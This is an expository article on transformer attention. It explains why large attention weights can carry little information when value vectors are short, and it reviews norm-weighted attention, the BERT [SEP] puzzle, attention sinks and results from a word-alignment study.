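# Value-vector norms and the gap between attention weight and information contributed

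## How an attention head combines what it reads

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and this type of neural network is now behind almost all large language models. Its distinctive part is the attention head, which updates the model's representation of one word by mixing in information from other words. The head gives each of those words a weight between 0 and 1, multiplies each word's vector by its weight, and adds up the results. Researchers often draw the weights as a map and take the largest ones to mark the words that mattered, but a word with most of the weight contributes very little if its vector is very short.

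### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. This vector had 512 entries in the original transformer and has 2,880 in gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025.

Each position in the text has its own running vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer of the model computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream after any layer is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far.

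A layer consists of a feed-forward network, which processes each position on its own, and attention, which moves information between positions. Attention has several heads that run in parallel. The original transformer has eight heads per layer, and gpt-oss-120b has 64.

### One head, step by step

To update position i, a head multiplies the vector x_i that the stream holds there by a learned matrix W_Q to get a query. It also multiplies the vector x_j at each position j it can attend to by another learned matrix, W_K, to get that position's key. The score of position j is the dot product of the query and that key, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Vaswani and colleagues then divide every score by √d', where d' is the number of entries in a key (64 in their model), because they suspected that very large scores would make the gradients extremely small during training.

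The positions the head can attend to depend on the model. In a model that generates text from left to right, position i can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In BERT, an older Google model that many early studies of attention used, each position can attend to the whole passage.

Softmax turns the scores s_ij into attention weights:

α_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_n exp(s_in)

If three tokens score 3, 1 and 0, their attention weights are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The weights always sum to 1.

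So far the head has settled only where to look. What it takes from each token is the value vector, v(x_j) = x_j W_V + b_V, which comes from a third learned matrix and (in some models) a constant vector b_V called a bias. The head averages the value vectors using the attention weights. In the original transformer this average has 64 entries and the stream has 512, so one more learned matrix, the output matrix W_O, maps the result back to the size of the stream:

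y_i = (Σ_j α_ij v(x_j)) W_O

Textbook accounts usually concatenate the outputs of all the heads and multiply the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that splitting this matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's output by its own block, and adding the products to the residual stream gives exactly the same result. Here, W_O means one head's block.

Matrix multiplication is linear, so it makes no difference whether the head averages first and transforms afterwards or the other way round. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, use this to move the output matrix inside the sum:

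y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j), with f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

The computation is the same as before, but each token now has its own term. The transformed value vector f(x_j) is what token j would add to the stream if its attention weight were 1. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) gives the same sum, without the bias, for current models such as Llama-3.1-8B.

If the three tokens weighted above have hypothetical value vectors (0.1, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 3), respectively, the head's output is about (0.31, 0.24). The first token receives 84% of the attention but contributes only (0.08, 0) to that output. The second receives 11% and contributes (0.23, 0.11). Someone who saw only the weights would therefore mistake the first token for the largest contributor.

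A large attention weight can multiply a small vector because separate matrices produce the two factors. The weight α_ij depends on W_Q, W_K and every position the head can attend to, since the softmax normalizes over all of them. The vector f(x_j) depends only on W_V, b_V, W_O and token j, so it is the same for every position that attends to that token. Elhage and colleagues describe the choice of source token as completely separable from what the head moves. But both factors are computed from the same x_j, so training can still produce a relationship between them.

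Because the attention weights sum to 1, the value bias b_V adds the same constant, b_V W_O, to every output of the head, whichever tokens it attends to. The regrouped sum divides this constant among the tokens in proportion to their weights.

### Why a head cannot attend to nothing

An exponential is never zero, so every visible token gets some weight, however poor the match. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the weights, so scores of −97, −99 and −100 give the same 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 as scores of 3, 1 and 0. Even if no visible token is useful at some position, the head distributes a full unit of attention among them. It can add little to the stream only if the vectors it averages are short or cancel out.

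Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, coined the term "attention sink" for a token, often the first in the text, that receives much attention from most positions whatever its meaning. In Llama-2-7B they found heavy attention to the first token in every layer above the bottom two. They argue that a head has to put its spare attention somewhere, and that the opening tokens are easy for training to use because they are visible from nearly every later position. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, cites a finding that the first token gets the largest weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and similar models.

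Xiao and colleagues also tested whether the opening tokens matter because of their meaning. They had Llama-2-13B predict a long book while keeping only the most recent 1,024 tokens in memory, and its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 5,158. Perplexity was 5.40 when the model kept the first four tokens and the most recent 1,020, and 5.60 when four line breaks replaced those first four tokens. Position therefore matters far more than meaning here. The experiment shows less about what a sink's value vector adds, because removing a sink from memory also removes its large term from the softmax denominator, which increases the weights on all the remaining tokens.

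*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) provides cleaner evidence that the sum-to-one rule is the cause. It reports on single-head models trained on a toy task built around a trigger token. Across 1,000 test examples, the softmax model put nearly all its attention on the first position everywhere except at the trigger. The same model with ReLU attention, which does not force the weights to sum to 1, did about as well on the task and put almost no attention on the first position. A one-layer toy model is much simpler than a language model, but the comparison changes only the attention function.

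Some recent models relax the rule that a head's attention weights sum to 1. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head has a learned bias in the softmax denominator that allows it to attend to no token. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the head adds one learned score to the list before the softmax, then discards the weight that goes to it without rescaling the others. The weights on real tokens can then sum to much less than 1. This is mathematically the same as adding an invisible token whose value vector is zero, so attention to that token adds nothing to the output.

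### Reading attention maps as explanations

People took to reading attention weights because they are easy to display. Each pair of tokens has one non-negative number, and each row sums to 1, so a single picture can show a head's behaviour. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention could make models more interpretable, and noted that many of their heads seemed to track sentence structure. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, later measured this in BERT by treating the word a head attended to most as its prediction. One head matched determiners such as "the" to their nouns 94.3% of the time, against 51.7% for the best fixed-distance rule. Another matched direct objects to their verbs 86.8% of the time, against 40.0%. No single head did well on grammar as a whole, where the best one scored 34.5% and a trivial rule 26.3%. In 2026, Cunningham and Cirone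 still described analysing attention weights as a standard approach.

In 2019 researchers disagreed about whether such weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied mainly recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, with an attention layer on top. They found that the weights agreed only weakly with gradient-based and deletion-based measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could often produce nearly the same prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, found that erasing the highest weight in document classifiers usually left the decision unchanged, and concluded that attention predicts importance, but noisily. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights one text at a time, independently of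 the network that computes them, and that an explanation need not be the only possible one. When they trained a whole network to imitate the original predictions with different weights, the alternatives were less extreme and mostly worked poorly as guides for a simpler model, which scored 0.70 on film reviews with them and 0.91 with the ordinary weights. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) observed that these studies all used "explanation" narrowly, to mean which input words were most responsible for a prediction, and asked why anyone would use attention to find those words when saliency methods exist for that purpose. None of the three experimental papers tested a transformer, so they bear on BERT's heads only by analogy.

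Serrano and Smith's erasures are an early case of ablation, which means removing or zeroing part of a model to measure how its behaviour changes. Different ways of doing this may give different results. Serrano and Smith set an attention weight to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1, which gives every other token a larger share. Cunningham and Cirone set the token's transformed value vector to zero and leave that layer's attention weights unchanged, so only that token's term drops out of the sum. Jain and Wallace deleted the word from the input, which also changes whatever the network would have computed from it.

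### The [SEP] puzzle

The same study of BERT produced the finding that brought vector length into the discussion. BERT's input always contains [SEP], a special token that marks the end of each passage. Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on 1,000 stretches of Wikipedia, each with two passages and at most 128 tokens. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to [SEP]. Since [SEP] appears twice in each input, it would get about 1/64 of the attention in a 128-token input if attention were spread evenly.

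Clark and colleagues proposed that attention to [SEP] is a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing, and that heads use it when their function does not apply. They saw this pattern in heads with a recognisable function. In the head that links direct objects to their verbs, for example, words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Another possible explanation was that [SEP] gathers a summary of the passage for other heads to use. In that case, heads should attend broadly across the passage when they update [SEP], but more than 90% of the attention from [SEP] goes to itself and the other [SEP].

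To test this, Clark and colleagues computed how strongly BERT's error at filling in hidden words responds to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] also becomes high, the response for [SEP] was very small, which is strange for the token that received the most attention. This response is a gradient, so it describes only small changes, and they did not remove the attention and rerun the model.

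The regrouped formula narrows down the possible reasons. If L is the model's error, then

∂L/∂α_ij = f(x_j) · ∂L/∂y_i

that is, the dot product of the token's transformed value vector with the direction in which the head's output affects the error. For this to be close to zero, either the error hardly depends on the head's output at that position, or f(x_j) points in a direction that makes no difference, or f(x_j) is short. In 2020 Kobayashi and colleagues argued that the vectors for [SEP] are short.

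## Multiplying attention by the length of the transformed value vector

If a heavily attended token can have a short vector, a measure of what a head takes from each token should include the vector's length as well as its weight. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed the simplest score that does this, the norm (length) of the token's whole term in the regrouped sum:

‖α_ij f(x_j)‖ = α_ij ‖f(x_j)‖

The norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Kobayashi and colleagues call their approach norm-based analysis, and Cunningham and Cirone call the score value-weighted attention. Norm-weighted attention is a clearer name because the norm is what multiplies the attention weight.

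Suppose a head gives three tokens the weights 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and their transformed value vectors are (−0.1, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 2). The vectors have lengths 0.1, 4 and 2. Multiplying each weight by its vector's length gives scores of 0.08, 0.60 and 0.10, which add up to 0.78. The first token gets 80% of the attention but supplies only about 10% of that total, while the second supplies about 77% and the third about 13%.

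The score is also exactly the distance the head's output would move if someone deleted that token's term and left the other terms alone. In the example, the output is (0.52, 0.10), and deleting the first token's term moves it by only 0.08. If the remaining weights are then rescaled to sum to 1, as in Serrano and Smith's erasures, the other two tokens get weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the output becomes (3, 0.5). A low score therefore means that the token's own vector adds little, but the token may still matter a great deal because of the attention it keeps away from the others.

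### What the scores say about the head's output

The length of a sum of vectors is never more than the sum of their lengths. This is the triangle inequality, and it puts a ceiling on the head's output:

‖y_i‖ ≤ Σ_j α_ij ‖f(x_j)‖ ≤ max_j ‖f(x_j)‖

The second step holds because a weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it. In the example, the output has length 0.53, which is below both the total of 0.78 and the longest vector's length of 4. If the head instead put 99% of its attention on the first token, its output length could be at most 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 4, or about 0.14.

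The bound guarantees that short terms produce a short output, but long terms can also produce a short output when the vectors point in opposite directions and cancel.

Unlike attention weights, the scores for a position don't sum to 1. Dividing each by their total gives a row-normalised form:

r_ij = α_ij ‖f(x_j)‖ / Σ_n α_in ‖f(x_n)‖

Normalising the scores gives the shares of 10%, 77% and 13% above. Kobayashi and colleagues use the scores without normalising them. The shares are easier to compare with an attention map, but they don't show how much the head writes, since dividing all three vectors by 100 would leave the shares unchanged.

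The drawback of raw lengths is that their scale varies between layers. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama-3.2-3B, where a value-vector norm of 1.0 may be the largest for a head in the first layer and the smallest in the last. Cunningham and Cirone test a version that divides each raw length by the length of the whole layer's output at position i, which keeps some information about how much each head matters within its layer. By the triangle inequality, these ratios add up to at least 1 over all heads and tokens, so they are not shares either.

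For one head at one position, all three versions rank the tokens identically, because each version divides all the scores by a single number. The rankings can differ after averaging over positions, because positions where the head's terms are long dominate an average of the raw scores, while an average of the normalised shares counts every position equally.

For a whole layer, Kobayashi and colleagues add up a token's terms from all the heads before taking the length:

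‖Σ_h α_ij^h f^h(x_j)‖

It matters whether the heads' weighted vectors are added before or after taking norms. Suppose two heads each give a token a weight of 0.5, and its transformed value vectors in those heads are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Each head's score for the token is 1, but the layer's score is 0 because the weighted vectors cancel, so position i receives nothing from that token in this layer. Adding the two attention weights, the corresponding calculation without norms, gives 1. The layer score suits questions about what one position receives from another, but it doesn't help find the head responsible.

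Kobayashi and colleagues compare their score with another correction available in 2020, Brunner and colleagues' "effective attention", which removes any part of a row of attention weights that has no effect on the head's output. Such a part exists whenever some combination of the transformed value vectors adds up to zero. In BERT, each head's transformed value vectors lie in a space of at most 64 dimensions, so such a combination must exist for passages of more than 64 tokens but may not exist for shorter ones. Kobayashi and colleagues found that effective attention is identical to raw attention on short inputs. On those inputs, a token with a very short transformed value vector can keep its full weight.

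They make a related criticism of gradients. The derivative of the output with respect to f(x_j) is α_ij, which measures how strongly the output would respond to a change in the vector but does not depend on the vector's length.

### Before or after the output matrix

Elhage and colleagues use a slightly different score in their interactive displays of attention heads. They multiply each attention weight by ‖v(x_j)‖, the length of the value vector before the output matrix, and describe the result as showing how big a vector the head moves from each position. They give much the same reason as Kobayashi and colleagues, whom they credit. Some heads attend to an earlier copy of the current token or, if there is none, to the first token. The value vectors at these fallback positions are small, so the positions fade from the display.

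The two scores can disagree because the output matrix W_O stretches some directions more than others. Suppose two tokens have value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and W_O triples the first entry and halves the second. The vectors start with equal lengths, but after multiplication by W_O, the first is six times as long as the second. In general, W_O can change the ratio between two value vectors' lengths by at most a factor equal to its largest stretch of any value vector divided by its smallest.

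A good reason to prefer the length after W_O, ‖f(x_j)‖, is that, unlike the length before it, it doesn't depend on how training happened to factor the product W_V W_O into two matrices. A head's output depends on that product and not on either matrix alone, according to a comment in the code of TransformerLens, an open-source library for interpretability research. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W_V with W_V A and W_O with A⁻¹ W_O (and changing the value bias in the same way as W_V) leaves the head's output exactly the same, but can change the lengths of its value vectors considerably.

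TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* documents an experimental option, off by default, that makes the two scores agree. It uses the singular value decomposition to split the product W_V W_O into two length-preserving matrices with a list of stretch factors between them. It then moves all the stretching into W_V, so the new W_O preserves lengths.

The length of the transformed vector takes little computation to find. The vector has as many entries as the residual stream, but its squared length is v (W_O W_Oᵀ) vᵀ, where v is the value vector. For BERT, W_O W_Oᵀ is only 64 by 64 and needs computing once per head.

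Whether the length is measured before or after W_O may make little difference for some purposes. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used head output norms to choose heads to switch off in three models, they could remove an average of 8.60% of heads with little loss of accuracy using the length before W_O, and 8.29% using the length after it. They compared whole heads, so their result doesn't show how often the choice would change the ranking of tokens within a head.

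The choice matters more when several heads share a value vector. Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which each head in a group has its own queries but all of them share one set of keys and values. *GTA* (2025) gives formulas in which each query head still produces its own output, and a single output matrix, W_O, combines these outputs. Each query head therefore has its own block of W_O, so a token has one value vector per group but one transformed value vector per query head.

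Before the output matrix is applied, a given token's value vector therefore has the same length for every head in a group, and any difference between the heads' value-weighted maps comes from attention alone. Afterward the lengths can differ widely, because one head's output block may shrink a vector that another's stretches. The refactoring above generally can't account for these differences across a whole group, since one shared W_V would have to absorb the effects of several different output blocks. It would work only if each head first got its own copy of the value matrix.

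Some developers also convert ordinary models to grouped-query attention after training. *Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization* (2026) proves that, for any inputs, the plain average of the original value matrices is the shared matrix with the smallest total squared error. If the attention weights are held fixed, the error in a head's weighted average is at most as large as the largest error in its value vectors, by the same reasoning as the bound above. But an average of vectors can be much shorter than the vectors. If one head's value vector for a token was (1, 0) and another's was (−1, 0), the shared one is zero. Value norms in a converted model therefore can't be compared directly with those in the original.

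Even the length after W_O can include a component that no later layer uses. Standard layer normalization subtracts the mean of the entries from each layer's input, so it completely removes a transformed value vector of (5, 5, 5, 5), which has length 10. By default, TransformerLens removes this mean component from the matrices that write to the residual stream, which can shorten the measured vectors without changing the model's predictions. Llama models use a simpler normalization that doesn't subtract the mean, so the component has to stay in those models.

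### Constants that every vector shares

A bigger problem is that length depends on where zero is. Add any fixed vector c to every transformed value vector in a head. Because the attention weights sum to 1,

Σ_j α_ij (f(x_j) + c) = y_i + c

The output shifts by c at every position, regardless of where the head attends. The shift contains no information about which tokens the head selected, but it changes the length of every transformed value vector and therefore every token's share.

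Adding (0, 5) to the three vectors in the example turns them into (−0.1, 5), (4, 5) and (0, 7). Their lengths become about 5.0, 6.4 and 7.0, and the shares become 75%, 18% and 7%, close to the raw attention weights. The longer the added vector, the closer the shares get to the weights, because the added part makes up nearly all of every vector. Adding (−4, 0) instead reduces the second token's vector to zero, so its share of the length falls from 77% to zero.

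In real models, the value bias supplies one such constant, b_V W_O. Kobayashi and colleagues kept it but dropped the output bias b_O, which the layer adds after summing its heads, reasoning that a fixed vector does not affect how tokens interact. The same argument applies to b_V W_O.

The value bias can't simply be deleted from the model, however. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, prove that the key bias is redundant and argue that the value bias matters more. A key bias adds the same number to all of a position's scores, which doesn't change the softmax result, whereas a value bias does affect the output.

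One remedy is to move it. TransformerLens does this by default when it processes a model's weights, using the formula

new b_O = b_O + Σ_h b_V^h W_O^h

and then setting the value biases to zero. The model's outputs stay the same. The library's documentation explains that the constant makes individual heads harder to interpret, and that it makes no difference which head the constant belongs to.

Moving the full value bias into b_O relies on the attention weights summing to 1. In gpt-oss-120b, a head can leave some of its attention unassigned. If it leaves a fraction s_i unassigned at position i, the value bias contributes (1 − s_i) b_V W_O there. This contribution varies across positions, so moving the full bias would change what the model computes.

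Moving the bias can also change the result of an ablation, even in an ordinary model. Zeroing a token's term before the move removes that token's share of the bias too, while zeroing it after the move leaves the full bias in place.

A model without a value bias may still have a constant of this kind. Standard layer normalization ends by adding a learned vector to every input, and the value and output matrices turn this vector into a fixed part of every f(x_j). TransformerLens folds the vector into the value bias, creating a bias if the model has none.

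The inputs can also share a large component that no bias term accounts for. *understanding counterbalancing subtractions* reports that the average residual-stream vector is far from zero in every layer, citing earlier results for BERT and GPT models and a quick replication in GPT-2 XL. Unless a head's matrices suppress that average, some of it will appear in every transformed value vector.

The broader remedy is to subtract the mean. If μ is the average transformed value vector, then

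y_i = μ + Σ_j α_ij (f(x_j) − μ)

and the lengths of the centred vectors f(x_j) − μ don't depend on any added constant. In the example, the plain average of the three vectors is about (1.3, 0.67). The centred vectors have lengths of about 1.55, 2.78 and 1.86, and the shares become 71%, 24% and 5%. They are the same whether or not (0, 5) was added first.

| Calculation | First token | Second token | Third token |
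|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Norm-weighted attention | 10% | 77% | 13% |
| Norm-weighted, after adding (0, 5) | 75% | 18% | 7% |
| Norm-weighted, after subtracting the mean | 71% | 24% | 5% |

So the first token again has the largest contribution, although its original vector was close to zero. A near-zero vector is far from the average when the average is large, and attending to it keeps the head from writing the average. Mean subtraction rests on the assumption that the average is the natural baseline, so when μ is long, any heavily attended token with a near-zero vector counts as a large contributor.

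It also requires choosing which tokens to average over. A mean over a large corpus will differ from a mean over one passage. A mean weighted by the head's own attention is y_i itself, which gives a different baseline at every position.

Moving only the value bias into b_O can have the same effect. If f(x_j) is close to zero with the bias included, the part that comes from the token must be close to −b_V W_O, so after the move the token's vector is about as long as b_V W_O. A short vector means that a head attending to the token writes almost nothing if the bias is included, but only that it writes little beyond its usual constant if the bias has been moved out.

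Despite its inconsistency over b_O, Kobayashi and colleagues' version therefore suits the [SEP] puzzle fairly well, because the question there was whether heads were doing nothing. Moving the bias out makes more sense for finding which tokens make a head's output vary. Both versions take little compute, so anyone ranking tokens by length can try both and check whether the ranking changes.

### What current tools display

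Interpretability tools have no standard score for attention. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) presents Anthropic's tool for exploring attention heads, which uses both raw and norm-weighted attention. Its central view colours each token by its largest raw attention weight. To look for distinct behaviours within a head, the tool selects the pairs of tokens with the highest norm-weighted attention, which the paper calls "attention output norm". This is the length of the attended token's vector after the value and output matrices, scaled by the attention weight.

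In one early-layer head of Claude Haiku 3.5, the selected pairs fell into three clear clusters, with the head attending between the two parts of a year (from "776" back to "1" in 1776), between the pieces of a long word, and from one line break to an earlier one. Selecting by length makes sense here because a pair with a large weight and a tiny vector is little help in understanding what the head writes.

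Summary statistics for whole heads still tend to use attention weights alone. The public code for the tool, Anthropic's *headvis*, lists an induction score among its metrics. This score is a head's average attention to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Neuronpedia (2026), a website that hosts the tool, uses the same kind of score to search the 192 heads of Qwen 3.5 0.8B. The score is a reasonable way to find heads that attend to the right position, but it doesn't measure how much information they move from it.

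### Where the differences in length come from

If all of a head's transformed value vectors had the same length, norm-weighted attention would be the attention map multiplied by a constant. Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much the lengths vary in BERT-base, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. For each head they computed the coefficient of variation of ‖f(x)‖, the standard deviation divided by the mean. It averaged 0.22, so a typical length was within 22% of the head's mean. The extremes were much further apart, running from 0.96 to 12.66 in the most variable head and from 1.35 to 6.15 even in the least variable one, which had a coefficient of 0.12.

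These figures include the value bias, and adding the same vector to every value vector can make their lengths more similar. In the three-token example, the coefficient of variation is 0.78 for the original vectors and 0.14 after adding (0, 5) to each. The spread in BERT might therefore be wider if the bias were moved out of the vectors.

The input vectors vary less in length. The coefficient of variation for ‖x‖ averaged 0.12 across BERT's layers, ranging from 0.06 in layer 7 to 0.23 in layer 12. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest layer normalization as a likely reason. After the step that subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, every vector in BERT-base has a length of √768, or about 27.7, so only the learned scaling and shift that follow can make the lengths differ.

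Most of the variation must then come from the transformation f, which stretches inputs more in some directions than in others. In each of the randomly selected heads that Kobayashi and colleagues measured, the largest stretch factor was at least 1.8 times the smallest. By comparison, an input at the top of the typical range of lengths (1.12 times the mean) is only about 1.27 times as long as one at the bottom (0.88 times the mean).

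The figure of 1.8 probably understates the effect. A BERT head projects 768 dimensions down to 64, so it discards most directions in its input, and the ratio can only apply to the directions it keeps. The length of a token's vector in a given head depends heavily on how much of the input lies in those 64 dimensions.

As a rough estimate from the averages, input length would account for about 30% of the squared variation if it varied independently of stretching, since 0.12² is about 30% of 0.22². But this share depends partly on which operations are counted as part of the transformation. Merging layer normalization's scaling and shift into the value matrix and bias would give every input the same length, and all of the variation would then be attributed to the transformation.

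A typical spread of 22% in vector length is too small to change most rankings. A vector 1.22 times the mean length is 1.56 times as long as one at 0.78 times the mean, so its token can overtake the other only if the other's attention weight is less than 1.56 times its own. The second token in the example overtook one with more than five times its attention weight only because its vector was 40 times as long. Including norms therefore matters mainly when vectors are unusually short or long, especially when the short ones belong to the tokens with the most attention.

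Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, measured how large that gap can be in diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens over many steps. They compared 10,000 attention sinks with 10,000 ordinary tokens on maths and coding problems. The average length of a value vector was 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for ordinary tokens in the model LLaDA, and 3.15 and 7.79 in another model, Dream. A sink in LLaDA therefore needs about 3.2 times as much attention as an ordinary token to contribute the same length. At these averages, a sink that received 80% of a head's attention would still contribute about 55% of the total length.

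## What changed in BERT and in a translation model when norms were counted

In BERT, the tokens that get the most attention tend to have short vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues showed this in 2020 by running BERT-base on the 992 Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues used and comparing attention weights with norm-weighted attention in all 144 heads.

They sorted the tokens into four groups: [CLS], a special token that opens every BERT input; [SEP]; periods and commas; and everything else. For each group, they added up the attention weights its tokens received and, separately, the norm-weighted scores, then averaged each total over positions, passages and the 12 heads of a layer.

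[CLS], [SEP] and punctuation had remarkably large totals when measured by attention weight, as Clark and colleagues had reported. They no longer dominated when measured by norm-weighted attention, and their totals were generally small. The totals were small partly because these three groups make up only about 11% of the tokens, so they would supply a small part of the total even if every token contributed equally.

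### Why heavy attention to [SEP] adds little

To find the source of the difference, Kobayashi and colleagues calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the attention weight α and the vector length ‖f(x)‖. This correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. It was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for periods and commas, and −0.06 for other tokens. Heavy attention to [SEP] therefore tends to go with a short vector, while weight and length are almost unrelated for other tokens.

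The paper describes this calculation in two ways. In the main text, the correlation is between the weight and ‖f(x)‖, but in the appendix it is between a token's average weight and its average norm-weighted score, α‖f(x)‖. The main text is almost certainly right. The weight is a factor in the norm-weighted score, and ‖f(x)‖ varies much less than the weight for ordinary tokens, so the appendix's version should give those tokens a strongly positive correlation instead of −0.06. The number of data points also fits the main text. The paper lists 17,443,296 for [CLS], one for every attention weight that [CLS] received. Averaging over positions first would have left one per head and passage, or 142,848.

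[CLS] has only one length per head and passage, so its negative correlation must come from differences between heads and between passages. The averages for individual heads show the same pattern for [SEP], with most heads combining either a large average weight with a short vector or a small weight with a longer one. The pooled correlation doesn't correct for differences between heads in the typical length of all their vectors. But ordinary words in the same heads show almost no correlation, which suggests that these differences alone don't explain the −0.69.

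This largely answers the [SEP] puzzle. A short f(x_j) is enough to explain why BERT's error barely responds to small changes in the attention to [SEP]. The response is the dot product of f(x_j) and the gradient of the error with respect to the attention output, so its size can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, whatever their directions.

Kobayashi and colleagues took this as support for the "no-op" interpretation. They measured the size of what [SEP] adds, but did not remove [SEP] or its vector to see how BERT's predictions would change. They also suggested designing an attention mechanism that can collect almost no information without relying on a token like [SEP]. The learned bias in gpt-oss-120b now allows roughly this.

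### Common words have shorter vectors

The tokens with short vectors are all very common. Out of about 30,000 entries in BERT's vocabulary, the period ranks 2nd by frequency, the comma 3rd, [SEP] 28th and [CLS] 50th. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore asked whether BERT gives shorter vectors to common tokens in general. They counted frequencies in a reconstruction of BERT's training data, averaged each token's attention weight and vector length over all 144 heads, and compared both averages with the token's frequency rank.

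A token's frequency rank had a rank correlation of 0.75 with its vector length and 0.06 with its attention weight. Rank 1 is the most common token, so rarer tokens tend to have longer vectors but don't get noticeably more attention. Kobayashi and colleagues concluded that BERT takes less information from common words by shortening their vectors, not by lowering their attention weights. This would make sense for a model that learns by filling in missing words, because a word like "the" appears almost everywhere and gives few clues.

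A footnote reports that without the special tokens, periods and commas, the correlation is still 0.69 for length but rises to 0.28 for weight. Among ordinary words, rarer ones therefore get somewhat more attention, which a few very common, heavily attended tokens had hidden. The result for length hardly depends on those tokens. But a rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the differences, and with a typical spread in length of 22%, the effect on most ordinary words is probably modest.

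### Word alignment in a translation model

In their second experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues could compare their results with human judgements. They trained a small German-to-English translation model on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. Its encoder processes the German sentence, and its decoder generates the English one. Each of the six decoder layers has four heads that attend from the current English position to the German words. The queries come from the decoder and the keys and values from the encoder, but each head's output is still a sum of terms α_ij f(x_j).

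Word alignment means finding which German word corresponds to each English word. A simple method picks the German word with the largest attention weight, but earlier studies had found the results noisy. Kobayashi and colleagues instead picked the word with the largest norm. For a whole layer, they compared the sum of its heads' weights with the layer's norm score. The norm score also accounts for cancellation between heads, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of vector length.

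The usual measure of quality is the alignment error rate. Human annotators mark some links between words as sure and others as merely possible, with every sure link also counting as possible. If A is the set of links a method proposes, S the sure links and P the possible ones, then

AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

The rate is zero if a method finds every sure link and proposes nothing outside the possible ones. Suppose there are four sure links and one that is only possible, and a method proposes five links, of which three are sure, one is only possible, and one is neither. Its error rate is 1 − (3 + 4)/(5 + 4), or about 22%. Kobayashi and colleagues treated any word linked to the end-of-sentence token as unaligned, so heavy attention to that token causes a method to miss sure links.

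A link to a German word could belong to either of two English words, because the decoder takes in one word while predicting the next. When it translates "ein Schüler" as "a student", it takes in "a" while predicting "student". If a head attends to "ein" at that step, the link is correct for the input word, "a", but wrong for the output word, "student". Kobayashi and colleagues scored the links both ways, feeding the model the reference translation so that the input was always correct.

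| Method | Error with the input word (%) | Error with the output word (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight, mean of all layers | 68.5 | 68.4 |
| Largest norm, mean of all layers | 60.4 | 62.9 |
| Largest weight, best layer | 29.8 | 47.7 |
| Largest norm, best layer | 25.0 | 41.4 |
| Largest norm, layer with the highest average norm | 25.0 | 83.0 |

These figures are averages over five training runs. In the best layer, using norms cut the error by 4.8 points with the input word and 6.3 points with the output word. For comparison, two programs built for word alignment, fast_align and GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. In a version of the model with eight heads per layer, using norms also cut the best-layer error from 38.7% to 26.3% with the input word and from 49.3% to 43.4% with the output word.

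Kobayashi and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to tokens such as the end-of-sentence token, which gets heavy attention but has a short vector. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, tested a simpler remedy on the same task. They set the weights on the end-of-sentence token and the final punctuation mark to zero, then picked the largest remaining weight. The error was 23.5% with the input word and 39.3% with the output word, both slightly lower than with norms. Differences in vector length among ordinary words therefore seem to add little here. But using norms doesn't require knowing in advance which tokens to exclude, and that isn't always obvious. In one of Ferrando and Costa-jussà's five training runs, the token with the near-zero vector was the final punctuation mark.

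They also give a reason not to treat every alignment error as a mistake in describing the model. When the decoder writes "gentlemen" after "ladies and", it can rely mostly on the English it has already produced. It can do this by attending to the final tokens, whose vectors are near zero, so the attention adds almost nothing from the German sentence. The decoder puts more than half its attention on these tokens for 49.1% of adpositions (mostly prepositions), compared with 6.8% of numerals. A human annotator would still link "gentlemen" to its German counterpart. A norm-based method can find that link too, since it picks the longest vector even when all of them are short, and it would then get credit for a German word that the model barely used.

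### What goes wrong when norms choose the layer

Finding the best layer requires human alignments. Kobayashi and colleagues tried to avoid using them by choosing the layer with the highest average norm. With the input word, this gave an error of 25.0%, the same as the best layer's. With the output word, the error was 83.0%, much worse than the 62.9% average over all layers.

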